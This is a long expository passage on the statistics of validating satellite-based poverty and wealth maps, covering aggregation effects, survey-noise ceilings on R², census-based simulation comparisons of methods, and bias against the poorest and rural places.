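Social scientists had met this problem by 1934, when Gehlke and Biehl correlated juvenile delinquency with house rents across census tracts, then merged the tracts into fewer, larger areas. The correlation strengthened from −0.50 to −0.76. A second series of correlations in the same paper also strengthened overall, from −0.56 to −0.62, but weakened at some point in between.

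*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed how large the effect can be. In the 1930 US census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 across individuals aged ten and over. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.77 across the 48 states and 0.95 across the nine census divisions. Treating the 0.95 as a description of individuals would greatly overstate the link between race and illiteracy.

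Robinson traced the effect to an equation that joins the two levels. Let p be the share of the first variable's variance that lies between areas, and q the same share for the second variable. Then

r (individuals) = √(p × q) × r (between areas) + √((1 − p) × (1 − q)) × r (within areas)

If half of the variance of each variable lies between areas, a correlation of 0.9 between areas and 0.5 within them gives 0.7 across individuals. Comparing area averages gives 0.9 because it leaves out the variation within areas. Robinson argued that correlations are hardly ever stronger within areas than across the whole population, so area correlations will nearly always be higher than individual ones. The same calculation applies to wealth maps, with predictions and measurements as the two variables and map cells as the individuals.

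Correlations can also change sign. Across individuals, being born abroad and being illiterate had a correlation of 0.12, because immigrants were somewhat less likely to be able to read. Across states, the correlation was −0.53, because states with many immigrants had few illiterate people overall.

Openshaw and Taylor (1979) merged the 99 counties of Iowa into larger zones in a very large number of ways. The correlation between the share of elderly residents and the share of Republican votes was 0.35 across counties, but after merging it varied widely with how they drew the zones. Reynolds (1998), in *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, notes that their correlations were most often close to the county-level value, which casts doubt on the older view that merging always strengthens a correlation.

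Reynolds then ran a controlled version of the experiment with artificial data for 400 regions, fixing both the correlation between two variables and how much neighbouring regions resembled each other. He merged the regions at random into different numbers of zones, 1,000 times for each number. When neighbours were equally similar on both variables, the average correlation stayed close to the original. When they were more similar on one variable than the other and the original correlation was 0.4, the average tended to rise. The correlations from individual mergers usually varied more when there were fewer zones. A score based on a few dozen districts can therefore depend a good deal on where the boundaries are drawn.

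Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, separates the effect of the size of the units from the effect of where their boundaries run. In Washington, D.C., the correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.28 across the city's 433 block groups and 0.32 across the 188 larger census tracts that contain them, an effect of size. Postal zones are larger than tracts and have different boundaries. The average postal zone was 56% non-white, compared with 72% for the average tract and 69% for the whole city.

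Moving district boundaries can change a map's R² even when the predictions and the number of districts stay the same. Suppose four villages along a road have measured wealth of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a map predicts 2, 1, 4 and 3. Its R² by village is 0.2. If the first two villages form one district and the last two form another, the district averages are 1.5 and 3.5 in both the measurements and the predictions, so R² is 1. If the first village is its own district and the other three form the second, the measured averages are 1 and 3, the predicted averages are 2 and 2.67, and R² is 0.44.

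Wong writes that the problem has no general solution and suggests reporting the range of results from several sets of units. *The modifiable areal unit problem in political science* recommends justifying one set of units on theoretical grounds where possible, and otherwise checking whether the result holds across several. For a wealth map, the natural choice is the unit at which people will use it. Chi and colleagues' pairs of figures for Togo and Nigeria are more informative than single figures, though R² within cantons would also have been useful.

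### Training on large areas and predicting small ones

Some quantities are available only as averages for large areas. The United Nations publishes its Human Development Index (HDI) only for whole countries. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person on a scale from 0 to 1. Other researchers have estimated it for provinces. In *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index using satellite imagery*, Sherman, Proctor and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,739 provinces and used it to estimate the index for 61,530 municipalities and 819,309 grid cells about 10 km wide.

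Their method depends on a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The features for each square kilometre of land are 4,000 numbers calculated from daytime images, plus measures of how bright its lights are at night. Suppose a square's HDI is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the share of its people who live in well-lit places. If a province has two equally populated squares with shares of 0 and 0.5, their HDIs are 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.6. Putting the province's average share of 0.25 into the same formula also gives 0.6, so weights that fit province averages can be applied to single squares.

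Most other models don't have this property. If the score were the square of a feature, two grid squares with feature values of 0 and 10 would have an average score of 50, but applying the formula to their average feature value of 5 would give 25.

Linearity solves the arithmetic, but the method also requires the relationship between features and HDI to be the same within provinces as between them. Robinson's immigrant example shows how this can fail. A model trained on the 1930 state averages would have learned that more immigrants meant less illiteracy, and would have wrongly predicted the highest literacy in immigrant neighbourhoods. Only measurements for the smaller units can rule out such an error.

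Accuracy also depended on how Sherman and colleagues averaged the features. The model explained 52% of the variation among provinces of the same country when they weighted each square by its population, but 24% when they weighted by land area. Because HDI describes people, empty land should count for little.

### How well the fine estimates did

Sherman and colleagues' model explained 96% of the variation in HDI across all provinces, but most of that came from the known national averages they added to its predictions. The 52% it explained within countries is a better measure of what the images contribute. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the estimates for areas smaller than a province.

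They tested these in three ways. First, they compared their municipal estimates with HDI figures that others had calculated for Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico. Second, they trained the same kind of model on provincial averages of the International Wealth Index and used it to predict the index for 51,996 DHS clusters. Third, they trained a model on the average night-time brightness of provinces and used it to predict the brightness of municipalities from daytime images alone.

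| Fine-scale test | All variation explained | Variation explained within provinces |
|---|---|---|
| HDI, municipalities in Indonesia | 61% | 53% |
| HDI, municipalities in Mexico | 45% | 29% |
| HDI, municipalities in Brazil | 48% | 20% |
| International Wealth Index, DHS clusters | 67% | 36% |
| Night-time brightness, municipalities worldwide | 70% | 57% |

The last column is the relevant one for judging small-area estimates. The figures in the middle column are higher partly because Sherman and colleagues shifted the predictions to match known averages, by province for HDI and wealth and by country for brightness.

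Mexico's R² of 0.29 means that the typical error is √0.71, or 84%, of the error from giving every municipality its province's average. The figure is 89% for Brazil and 69% for Indonesia. The satellite estimates are more accurate than provincial averages in all three countries, but not by much in Mexico and Brazil.

The dates may explain part of the difference. Indonesia's figures come from 2019, the year of the images, while those for Mexico and Brazil come from 2010. The definitions also differ. The Mexican figures use child survival instead of life expectancy, and household assets instead of income. Three countries are too few to tell how much of the gap comes from old data, different definitions or a weaker model.

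The wealth test covers many more countries, but it is less independent because the provincial averages for training and the cluster values for testing both came from one organisation, the Global Data Lab, and some of them are probably based on the same surveys. The brightness test covers the world, but brightness is much easier to see in an image than schooling or health.

Sherman and colleagues' model predicted health least well of the HDI's components. When they predicted each component separately, the model explained 56% of the variation within countries in income, 51% in adults' years of schooling and 5% in life expectancy. Sabina Alkire, who directs a poverty research centre at Oxford and did not take part in the study, said in DW's *Satellites add a new layer to global poverty data* (2026), "An undernourished child isn't visible from nightlights."

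The estimates also vary too little, a common fault of models trained to minimise squared error. In Mexico, their standard deviation is about half that of the census-based figures.

DW gives the example of Arcelia, a municipality of 33,000 people in the Mexican state of Guerrero. The state's HDI is 0.714, which counts as high development, while the satellite estimate for Arcelia is 0.617, or medium. The lower score is probably closer to the truth because the estimates beat state averages overall, but the evidence for any single municipality is weak. Luke Sherman himself spoke of "an approximate estimate" in an article from Stanford University (2026).

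For the study's best-known result, Sherman and colleagues divided each country's people into fifths by HDI, once with the provincial figures and once with their municipal estimates, and 58% of the world's population fell into different fifths. DW reported that 58% of people were in the wrong tier of the UN's index, but the study compared fifths within each country, not the UN's categories.

Some of the 58% who change fifths may not belong in their new one. Some people move because the municipal estimates are wrong, and others because their scores are close to a boundary. In countries without provincial data, the provincial method puts everybody in the middle fifth, so most people there have to move. Large moves are stronger evidence that provincial averages mislead. Of the people the provincial method puts in the bottom two fifths, the municipal method puts 8.5% in the top two.

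Rough estimates can still be useful. Sherman and colleagues simulated a Mexican programme meant for the tenth of the population with the lowest HDI. Choosing whole provinces reached 32.3% of the intended people, and choosing municipalities by estimated HDI reached 43.7%. The simulation assumes a particular spread of HDI within each municipality, because no data exist for individuals.

The RWI makes a smaller step of the same kind, from blocks of cells in training to single cells on the map. Its model uses trees, so the argument from linearity doesn't apply. The cell-level tests in Togo and Nigeria are therefore the only direct checks on whether the step worked across a whole country. The RWI is also coarser than it looks in thinly populated areas, because Chi and colleagues protected privacy by merging cells of 50 or fewer people with their neighbours and gave each merged group a single value.

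### From average wealth to poverty rates

Aid agencies often want to know what share of a district's households are poor. They can't work this out from average household welfare alone, even if the average is exact, because the share also depends on how unequal the households are. *When Aggregation Misleads* (Corral Rodas, 2025) studies what happens when researchers estimate household welfare using only the average characteristics of areas, such as satellite features.

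Suppose that log household consumption is normally distributed in two districts, with a mean in each that is one unit above the log of the poverty line. The poverty rate in each district is then Φ(−1/S), where S is the standard deviation of log consumption there and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If S² is 0.63 in one district and 1.12 in the other, their poverty rates are 10% and 17%. A model that gets both means right but assumes S² is 0.83 in both districts estimates a poverty rate of 14% for each.

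These variances come from Corral Rodas's simulation. He created 1,000 populations, each with 500,000 households in 100 areas, and drew a sample from each. One model used each household's own characteristics, and the other used only neighbourhood averages.

| Variance of log welfare within an area | Lowest area | Average area | Highest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.632 | 0.826 | 1.119 |
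| Model with household characteristics | 0.632 | 0.826 | 1.119 |
| Model with neighbourhood averages | 0.813 | 0.826 | 0.844 |

Neighbourhood averages explained only about 17% of the variation in welfare, against about 60% for household characteristics. The second model made up the difference by adding random variation of the same size everywhere. This made the variance right for the average area but nearly the same in every area, so a national check would not have revealed the problem. Its poverty rates were least biased where the assumed variance was close to the true one.

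The model also got average consumption in money wrong, although it got average log consumption right. Under the same normal distribution, average consumption is proportional to exp(S²/2). With an assumed variance of 0.83, the model overstated average consumption by about 10% in the most equal area and understated it by about 14% in the least equal one.

Corral Rodas recommends models that predict an area's poverty rate directly. The strongest opposing evidence is a comparison in Malawi, cited by Sherman and colleagues, where poverty maps made from a survey and satellite data had a correlation above 0.9 with maps made from the same kind of survey and a census. But maps with such a high correlation can show the same areas as poorest and still differ in the number of people classified as poor.

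Corral Rodas's argument limits what anyone can calculate from the RWI's averages. It doesn't make the averages wrong, since Chi and colleagues never used them to estimate poverty rates within cells.

### What each figure supports

| Reported result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| High R² across districts | Ranking districts, or dividing a budget among them | Choosing villages inside a district |
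| High R² across all the cells of a country | Telling richer cells from poorer ones nationwide | Comparing neighbouring cells |
| High R² within districts | Choosing among villages in one district | Comparing villages in different districts |
| Low R² across cells, high R² across districts | Using the map's district averages | Concluding that the cell values are wrong, since survey noise also lowers R² |
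| High R² for units as large as those in training | Filling in missing units of that size | Using finer estimates that nobody has tested |
| Accurate average wealth for an area | Comparing areas by their averages | Calculating how many households are poor |

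## What happens when the survey used as the truth is itself imprecise?

When Chi and colleagues tested the RWI on single cells in Togo and Nigeria, the "true" wealth of a cell was the average of about seven to nine households. Interviewing different households in the same cell would have given a different average. Part of the disagreement between the map and the survey is therefore the survey's own error, but all of it lowers the map's measured accuracy.

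### How high a perfect map can score

Suppose that households in a cell vary around the cell's true average with a variance of H. The average of n randomly chosen households then differs from the true average by a random error with a variance of N = H/n, which is the survey noise. If the true averages have a variance of V across the country, the survey's averages have a variance of V + N. Even a perfect map misses them by N, so its R² is

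ceiling = 1 − N / (V + N) = V / (V + N)

If the true cell averages have a variance of 1, households within a cell have a variance of 1.4, and the survey samples seven households per cell, the sampling noise in each survey average has a variance of 1.4/7 = 0.2. Even perfect predictions of the true averages would then have an expected R² of only about 1/1.2, or 0.83, when tested against the survey.

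An imperfect map also has its own mean squared error, E. If its errors are unrelated to the survey's, the tester measures E + N:

R² (measured) = 1 − (E + N) / (V + N) = (1 − E/V) × V / (V + N)

The term 1 − E/V is the map's real R², measured against the true averages. The R² measured against the noisy survey is the real R² times the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.83, a map with a real R² of 0.70 has a measured R² of 0.70 × 0.83, or 0.58. The same rule holds for r².

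| Households per place | Noise | Ceiling, true variance 1 | Reading for a map with a real R² of 0.70 | Ceiling, true variance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 45 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The last column describes a region where places are much alike. With seven households per place, a perfect map would score only 0.60 there.

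DHS clusters are towards the lower end of the table. *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level* (2025) reports that clusters in Tanzania's 2015–16 survey had 12 to 22 households each. Partly for this reason, it treats the wealth index as an approximation rather than objective truth.

Poverty rates are noisier than wealth averages, because each household contributes only a yes or a no. The variance of a rate p estimated from n households is p(1 − p)/n. *Small Area Estimation with Geospatial Data* (Merfeld, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a primer for the UN Statistical Commission, gives the example of Malawi's 2019 national survey. Interviewers visited no households in 121 of the country's 420 traditional authorities, the administrative level below districts, and a median of 32 households in the others. If half the households in an area are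 poor, 32 interviews give a variance of 0.0078 and a standard error of 8.8 percentage points, so the estimate could plausibly be 35% or 65%.

If the true poverty rates of these areas had a standard deviation of 15 points, the ceiling would be 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0078), or 0.74. The real ceiling would be lower, because the 32 households come from a few villages and neighbours tend to have similar levels of poverty. If the 32 households provided only as much information as 16 unrelated ones, the ceiling would be 0.59.

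### Measuring the noise

A tester corrects a score for noise by dividing it by the ceiling, which requires an estimate of N. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests a model of aid allocation on an invented population, gets this estimate from the simulator, which records the true values. Real surveys lack the true values but contain repeated measurements, because each household in a village provides a separate reading of the village's wealth.

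Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare models with noisy brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) examines a common solution, which is to split the repeated recordings into two halves, correlate the halves and correct for their smaller size. A survey tester can split each cell's households in the same way. In the example above, the average of each half has a noise variance of about 0.4, so the two halves have a correlation of 1/1.4, or 0.71. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts this to 0.83, the ceiling for the full sample.

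The published results for Togo allow a cruder estimate. The RWI explained 76% of the variation among cell averages and 60% among individual households, each of which is a sample of one. With an average of 6.7 households per cell, the two figures are consistent if the household variance is about a third of the true variance between cells. The ceiling for cells would then be 0.95, and the map would explain about 80% of the variation in the true averages, so noise would have lowered the RWI's score by only about four percentage points. The same calculation has no solution for Nigeria, where the household figure was higher than the cell figure. The Togolese estimate could also be off, because household and cell figures use different weights.

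The usual variance formula, p(1 − p)/n, also fails in very small samples. If all five sampled households in an area are poor, the estimated poverty rate is 100% and the formula gives a variance of zero, as if the survey had measured the area exactly.

Some survey errors don't shrink when more households are included. Burke and colleagues report that changing the recall period or the list of items in a spending questionnaire can produce estimates more than 25% too low compared with household diaries. Splitting the households into halves would not reveal this error, because both halves answer the same questions. Tests of crop yield maps have a similar problem. Agricultural officers often estimate yields by eye or from their desks. Burke and colleagues compared ministries' provincial figures with yields from household surveys in three African countries. Where such sources conflict, a map's measured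 accuracy depends on which one the tester treats as the truth.

### Villages that are not where the data put them

The DHS deliberately adds a different kind of error when it shifts the published locations of its clusters by up to 2 km in towns and, with few exceptions, up to 5 km in the countryside. The wealth figures stay the same, but researchers training or testing a model match them to the wrong pieces of land.

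These shifts are large compared with the RWI's 2.4 km cells. If every direction and every distance up to the limit were equally likely, only about 54% of urban clusters and 23% of rural ones would stay in their own cell. For most rural clusters, the model would then use the roads and roofs of a neighbouring cell.

Suppose that true wealth has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is shared across a neighbourhood about 10 km wide and 0.2 is specific to each cell. A tester has a perfect map but looks up each village in the wrong cell of the right neighbourhood. The village's own 0.2 and the wrong cell's 0.2 both count as error, so R² is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. If the tester instead averages the map over the neighbourhood, only the village's own 0.2 counts as error and R² is about 0.8. Chi and colleagues averaged their features over blocks of four or sixteen cells for this reason. Averaging reduces the error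 but can't recover the variation specific to each cell, and a model trained on averaged features has little chance of learning it.

When researchers have exact household locations, they can choose how large an area to use around each one. *On the use of geospatial data in small area estimation* (Tzavidis, Perfetti Villa and Chasiotis, 2026) describes this choice as a trade-off, because a small radius captures local conditions but is noisier, and a large one smooths them away.

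The effect of displacement depends on the spatial unit. The primer by Merfeld and colleagues cites evidence that random offsets reduce accuracy only slightly, but it mainly covers estimates for districts and sub-districts, and a village shifted by 3 km is usually still in the same district. This evidence is much less informative about maps of single cells. Displacement affects only tests that use DHS clusters, so it affects all of the RWI's cross-validation but not its tests on the Togolese and Nigerian government surveys.

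### A Mexican survey treated as a census

Dividing one map's score by a ceiling corrects the score, but this requires assumptions about the survey's errors. Researchers can avoid these assumptions if they know the true value for every area.

Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025) created this situation in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, using Mexico's 2015 Intercensal Survey. The survey includes roughly 3.9 million households, according to *A Map of the Poor or a Poor Map?* (Corral, Himelein and colleagues, 2021), which used the same data in a related experiment. It is large enough that Corral, Henderson and Segovia could treat it as a census of an imaginary country and calculate each municipality's "true" poverty rate from all its households.

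Corral, Henderson and Segovia then drew 500 samples from the imaginary country, each standing in for an ordinary household survey. From every sample they estimated poverty in small areas by several methods and compared the results with the true rates. The repetition let them measure both bias, which is a method's average error across the samples, and mean squared error, which also reflects how much its estimates vary from sample to sample. If a municipality's true rate is 40% and three samples give estimates of 30%, 40% and 50%, the method has no bias there, but its typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, is about 8 points.

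The simplest method, the direct estimate, is the poverty rate among the households the survey interviewed in the municipality. Traditional poverty mapping improves on it by adding other data, in one of two ways. Household-level models use the survey to estimate how income depends on characteristics such as schooling and housing, then simulate an income for every household in the census. Area-level models predict each municipality's poverty rate from its average characteristics.

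The machine-learning method was gradient boosting, which was also used to build the RWI. The researchers gave it three sets of data about municipalities: census averages, publicly available geographic data, and both together. The second set is closest to what most satellite-based maps use.

Corral (2021), in *Producing high quality small area estimates of poverty*, had presented early results for 1,865 municipalities:

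| Method | Data used besides the survey | Mean squared error against the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Household-level model | Census records of individual households | Smallest |
| Gradient boosting on villages and neighbourhoods | Census averages | Almost as small |
| Gradient boosting on municipalities | Public geographic data | Second largest |
| Direct estimate | None | Largest, although it had the least bias |

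In these early runs, adding geographic data to the census averages increased the model's error. The model relied mainly on the census averages.

Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez became less favourable to machine learning between their 2023 working paper, *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, and the 2025 journal article. The working paper concluded that machine learning could rival traditional methods that need more data. With geographic data alone, however, it performed poorly against the true poverty rates, and it did no better than traditional maps at choosing whom to help. The journal article reports that machine learning does worse than traditional methods, largely because data from satellites and similar sources predict poverty weakly. Even with the same data, it gives more biased poverty rates, particularly in the poorest areas. One likely cause is that such models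 pull extreme values toward the average.

The simulation could overstate or understate how well machine learning would do in practice. Its samples came from the same questionnaire and year as the data used as the truth, so gradient boosting had an easier task than it would with a real survey and a five-year-old census. But the geographic data were ready-made indicators for whole municipalities, and the simulation did not apply a neural network to the images. The primer by Merfeld and colleagues reports that deep-learning models can raise R² by up to 0.2 over gradient boosting, although they need more training data than a typical national survey provides.

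### Tests against full censuses

Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025), in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, ran the same kind of experiment in seven countries: Burkina Faso, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Vietnam. They drew 100 samples from each country's census records, using a design that imitated the country's real surveys. They then combined each sample with public satellite indicators and compared the resulting estimates with the census.

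Their traditional method was the empirical best predictor, a linear model that adjusts its prediction for an area towards what the sampled households in that area report. They set it against three methods that combine many trees or rules. Averaged over the countries, the results were:

| Method | Correlation with the census | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical best predictor | 0.829 | 0.135 |
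| Cubist (trees with linear formulas) | 0.868 | 0.110 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.885 | 0.096 |
| Boosted regression forests | 0.822 | 0.159 |

A correlation of 0.885 means gradient boosting explained about 78% of the variation, compared with about 69% for the linear model. Each census average comes from far more households than a survey would visit, so noise can account for very little of the remaining 22%.

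This partly contradicts the Mexican results. With the same data, Merfeld and colleagues found machine learning more accurate than a traditional model, while Corral and colleagues found it more biased. But these two findings can both be true if the machine-learning estimates vary less. A method whose estimates are always 3 points too high has a mean squared error of 9, compared with 36 for an unbiased method whose errors have a standard deviation of 6 points.

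The two studies also measured different things. Corral and colleagues estimated poverty rates throughout, while Merfeld and colleagues mostly estimated an asset index, which is partly visible to satellites as buildings and lights. Merfeld and colleagues estimated poverty only in Malawi and Tanzania, whose censuses don't record spending. There they used a household survey to predict each census household's spending from its assets, so the "true" poverty rates were also model estimates. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest against a census asset index in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, and they caution that agreement with such an index does not establish accuracy for consumption poverty.

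Mexico and Brazil are unusual because their censuses record incomes. Dang, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alternative Approaches to Small Area Estimation of Poverty*, used five rounds of these censuses to compare methods that combine survey and census data. Models that used household or village data were usually more accurate than models that used only municipality-level data, and differed little from one another. This fits Corral's early results, in which gradient boosting on village census averages came close to the best household model. The comparison also suggests that the geographic data in the Mexican simulation were at a disadvantage because they described whole municipalities, whereas Merfeld and colleagues used satellite indicators for groups of villages.

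Dang and colleagues also found a reason to distrust some earlier comparisons of machine learning with linear models. Each household in a survey has a weight, which is the number of households it represents. Using these weights in a linear model without rescaling them within areas greatly reduced its accuracy in Mexico. A researcher who did this would overrate machine learning relative to linear models.

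Another apparent conflict arises because two studies of Mexico used different benchmarks. In *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico*, Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues found that combining satellite images with a survey gave more accurate estimates of municipal poverty than the survey alone. Corral and colleagues found that geographic data performed poorly, but they compared their estimates with maps that used a census as well as a survey. In their early results, gradient boosting with geographic data did beat the direct survey estimates. Merfeld and colleagues estimate in their primer that adding geographic data brings the same gain as making the survey three to seven times as large, but they still call such data second-best to a recent census.

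These studies therefore support using satellite-based maps where the alternative is a handful of interviews per area, and count against using them where a recent census is available. Newhouse reviews such applications in *Small Area Estimation of Poverty and Wealth Using Geospatial Data* and likewise concludes that public data from satellites and phones predict poverty and wealth accurately when checked against censuses.

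### When noise lowers every score and when it picks the wrong map

Most mapmakers have no census to test against, so they calculate R² against direct estimates from a survey. In the Mexican simulation, this check was misleading about which method was best. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* explains that direct estimates are noisy, so a method's agreement with them can differ greatly from its agreement with the true rates. Poverty mappers also usually calculate R² as r², the squared correlation, which ignores bias.

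Survey noise that is unrelated to the maps' errors lowers every map's score but can't by itself favour one map. It multiplies each map's real R² by the same ceiling, so in the earlier example, maps with real values of 0.70 and 0.60 would be expected to score 0.58 and 0.50.

The better map's lead is less secure, however, when the test is small. Suppose the two maps' errors are independent and normally distributed, and the tester compares the maps on 50 places. With perfect measurements, the worse map would have the higher R² about one time in six. This rises to about one time in four with a noise variance of 0.2, and about one in three with a noise variance of 1. On 1,000 places with a noise variance of 0.2, it would happen about once in a thousand tests.

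Bias can mislead a tester even when the noise is small. A method that overestimates every municipality's poverty rate by 15 points has a higher r² than one whose errors are irregular but never exceed 5 points. Yet a government that wants to know how many people are poor should use the second method.

A less accurate map can score much better than a more accurate one when its errors resemble the survey's. This happens if a mapmaker tests a map against the same survey that trained it, because the map may have absorbed some of that survey's noise. Suppose the true values have a variance of 1 and the survey's noise has a variance of 0.5. Map A's errors are unrelated to the survey's. Map B has slightly larger errors of its own and also copies 40% of the survey's noise in each place. Map B is less accurate than Map A, but it can match the survey more closely because it shares some of the survey's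 noise.

| | Real R² | R² against the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Map B | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| The survey's direct estimates | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last row is the extreme case because it compares direct estimates with themselves. They agree perfectly, although they had the largest errors in the Mexican simulation. Traditional methods that adjust towards the direct estimate, such as the empirical best predictor, gain some of the same advantage in this kind of test. Cross-validation removes this advantage by holding out the households that supply the test values. Testing on a separate survey, as Chi and colleagues did in Togo and Nigeria, also removes it.

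Direct estimates also exist only where interviewers went. All four methods in the seven-country study were less accurate in areas outside the sample. The empirical best predictor lost the most accuracy, partly because it had no surveyed households there to adjust its estimates towards. A comparison limited to sampled areas would therefore understate gradient boosting's advantage. *Small Area Estimation of Poverty in Four West African Countries* (Edochie, Newhouse and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in Burkina Faso, where satellite-based estimates correlated highly with census-based ones in sampled areas but only moderately elsewhere.

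Researchers without a census to test against can reduce the noise by comparing estimates for larger areas. For Mozambique, Tzavidis and colleagues used a survey of 13,656 households in 154 districts, an average of fewer than 90 per district. They compared their estimates with direct survey estimates for both districts and provinces, because the provincial survey estimates are reliable. The check was good enough to detect the effect of an outdated census. When they replaced the 2017 census with the 2007 one, agreement fell, and the model underestimated consumption and overestimated poverty in some places, mostly urban ones.

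## Which places does a good average score hide?

Large errors in one direction for one kind of place, like the overestimated poverty in Mozambique's towns, may not lower R² much, because R² adds up squared errors from everywhere and doesn't reflect whether each prediction was too high or too low. Wealth maps commonly err in this way by making the poorest places look less poor than they are and by misjudging the countryside relative to towns.

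### Why the poorest villages look less poor

Suppose three villages have the same roads, roofs and phone coverage but measured wealth of −2, −1 and 0. A model that uses only these features must give all three the same value. Predicting −1, their average, gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, and any other value gives a total larger than 2. A model that minimises squared error therefore chooses the average, which is too high for the poorest village and too low for the richest.

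The size of the effect follows from R². Let y be a village's wealth and ŷ its prediction, both measured from the national average. Then y = ŷ + u, where u is the part of wealth that the features can't account for. If the model predicts the average wealth of villages with the same features, u is uncorrelated with ŷ, which gives

Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(u), so R² = Var(ŷ) / Var(y)

Cov(ŷ, y) = Var(ŷ)

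slope of ŷ on y = Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²

The slope is how much the average prediction changes when true wealth changes by one unit. With an R² of 0.6, villages two standard deviations below the mean have an average prediction only 1.2 standard deviations below it. The next table gives the result for each fifth of villages, in standard deviations of village wealth, assuming that wealth and predictions are normally distributed.

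| Villages by true wealth | Average wealth | Average prediction | Average error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | −1.40 | −0.84 | +0.56 | 0.77 |
| Second fifth | −0.53 | −0.32 | +0.21 | 0.54 |
| Middle fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.53 | 0.32 | −0.21 | 0.54 |
| Richest fifth | 1.40 | 0.84 | −0.56 | 0.77 |

The errors cancel over the whole country, so a test of overall bias alone would miss them. The map also shows too few very poor villages. A tenth of villages have wealth more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, but only about 5% of predictions are that low.

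Villages with a prediction of −1.2 have an average wealth of −1.2, so someone who looks up one of them is not misled on average. The bias appears only when someone starts with the villages that are truly poorest and checks their predictions. Stretching the predictions can't correct this bias without creating another. Dividing every prediction by 0.6 would give the poorest villages the right average, but it would lower R² from 0.6 to 0.33 and make the villages with the lowest predictions look poorer than they are.

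The derivation assumes that the model's predictions are right on average for villages like those it trained on. If they aren't, the model can shrink differences in wealth by more or less than R² suggests. In general, the slope is the correlation r times the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to that of the measured values. Sherman and colleagues' estimates of human development in Mexican municipalities vary about half as much as the census-based figures, so the slope there can't exceed about one half, whatever the correlation. The derivation also assumes a straight-line relationship. If wealth has a long tail of very poor villages, their average error can differ from the table's.

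Survey noise accounts for part of the gap. In some villages that a survey records as extremely poor, the interviewers happened to visit households poorer than the village average. If noise makes up a sixth of the variance of the survey's averages, as in the earlier example with seven households per cell, the villages measured at −2 have an average true wealth of about −1.67. A prediction of −1.2 is then about 0.47 too high instead of 0.8.

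### Errors that separate town from country

A model's predictions will shrink toward the average as long as its features describe wealth imperfectly. But the model can in principle avoid a bias across all rural places if the features show which places are rural. Suppose its rural predictions were 0.1 too high on average. Lowering them all by 0.1 would reduce its squared error, so a model that had minimized its squared error would not have this bias.

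In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), the last of whom also helped create the RWI, examined such maps in ten countries. They used DHS clusters in Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, an asset index for Mexican municipalities, and average household income in 2,331 areas of the United States. For India they used estimates of consumption per person from a statistical model. They merged India's 522,344 small rural units into 59,832, partly to reduce the imbalance with its 3,524 urban ones.

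They described each place with 4,000 numbers calculated from satellite images, then fitted a separate linear model for each country, with a penalty on large weights. They trained each model on a random three-quarters of the country's places and tested it on the rest, repeating the split 100 times. The average R² ranged from 0.47 in the Philippines to 0.70 in Colombia.

Across the ten countries, the models overestimated wealth in rural places and underestimated it in urban ones. These errors don't affect a ranking if the places stay in the right order, so Aiken and colleagues also compared ranks. They then simulated an aid programme that selects the poorest fifth of places in each country, using either the survey's measurements or the model's predictions.

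| Country | Average rank of rural places in the map | Rural share of places chosen with the survey | Rural share of places chosen with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Too rich | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Colombia | Too rich | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Honduras | No clear bias | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Kenya | Too rich | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Nigeria | Too poor | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Mexico | Too rich | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Indonesia | No clear bias | 97.8% | 96.5% |
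| India | Too rich | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Philippines | Too poor | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| United States | Too poor | 50.0% | 52.1% |

Using the map to target aid gave rural places too little in eight countries and too much in the Philippines and the United States. An average rank can hide such errors. In Nigeria, the map ranked rural places slightly too poor overall, but using it for a programme aimed at the poorest fifth selected too few of them, because that selection depends only on the bottom of the ranking.

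These shifts are small compared with the programme's other mistakes. The programme should have chosen the poorest fifth of places, but the map missed 29–46% of them, depending on the country. Most of those mistakes must have replaced one rural place with another. The shifts are larger relative to the number of urban places chosen. In the Philippines, urban places made up 9.7% of those chosen with the survey and 6.4% of those chosen with the map, a drop of about a third.

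### Two causes that work against each other

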